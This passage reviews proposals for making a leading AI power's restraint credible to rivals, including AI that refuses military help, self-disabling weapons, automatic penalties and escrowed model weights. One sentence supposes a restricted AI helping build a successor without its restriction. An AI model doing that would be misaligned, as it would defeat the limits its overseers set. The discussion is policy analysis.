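A foreclosure guarantee would remove the ability to attack instead of punishing its use. The United States might build AI systems that couldn't design decisive weapons, or that refused to help overthrow foreign governments. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Even if they could, a rival would need proof that the United States had no secret data centre running a different system, which would be very hard to provide. An AI with no military skills might still make scientific discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest also warn that a restriction nobody could remove might prevent developers from correcting a dangerous mistake in the AI.

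The same idea could apply to weapons. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked, but either side might try to deceive them about whether an attack had happened. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would need to detect only its own location, which is simpler. Even so, the rival would have to know that most of the American arsenal had such limits and that nobody could remove them.

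Patell and Guest also consider systems that would automatically damage important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. They compare these with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty can therefore depend on other governments to enforce it. A system built into American data centres would avoid that weakness, but a false alarm or a rival's trick could set it off.

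Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough and that restraint would be hard to prove to a rival certain of American dominance and hostility. Most rivals would be less certain, so several modest measures together might reassure them enough to prevent a war. This is the more convincing part of their case, because the measures need only bring p below the level at which war looks better than waiting.

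### Weapons technology held for the weaker side

Pimpale proposes a deposit that would help the victim of a broken promise as well as punish whoever broke it. Under a treaty, the leading state would place military technology in escrow, such as its previous generation of missile designs or the weights (the numbers that determine behavior) of an AI model. If the leader violated the treaty, the weaker state would receive the technology. The technology should be good enough to let that state do serious damage, but not good enough to tempt it to attack.

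He uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why a leader might agree. A driver finds a stranded traveller in the desert who has no cash and promises to pay on reaching home. The driver cannot enforce the promise, so the traveller hands over a driving licence that would cost more to replace than the ride. A leading state that wanted a treaty would likewise benefit from making its own promise enforceable.

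The main objection, which Pimpale recognises, is that a state with much better AI could hide its violations, and that hiding them would become easier as its lead grew. He suggests using closely supervised human inspectors from the weaker state, along with AI inspectors whose memories both sides could erase after an inspection of a secret site. But the weaker state would have to trust AI that it probably couldn't have built, running on machines that its opponent might have altered.

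This kind of escrow would also do little to deter a surprise attack. A government with ten minutes' warning can't use missile designs that take years to build. Model weights would be quicker to use, but the state would still need enough computers to run them and factories to make what the models designed. The dominant power would also know the flaws in the older technology it had placed in escrow. Escrow could still discourage a slow build-up that inspectors might notice in time. To deter a surprise attack, the weaker state would need a weapon that already worked, and the dominant power would have to decide not to look for it.
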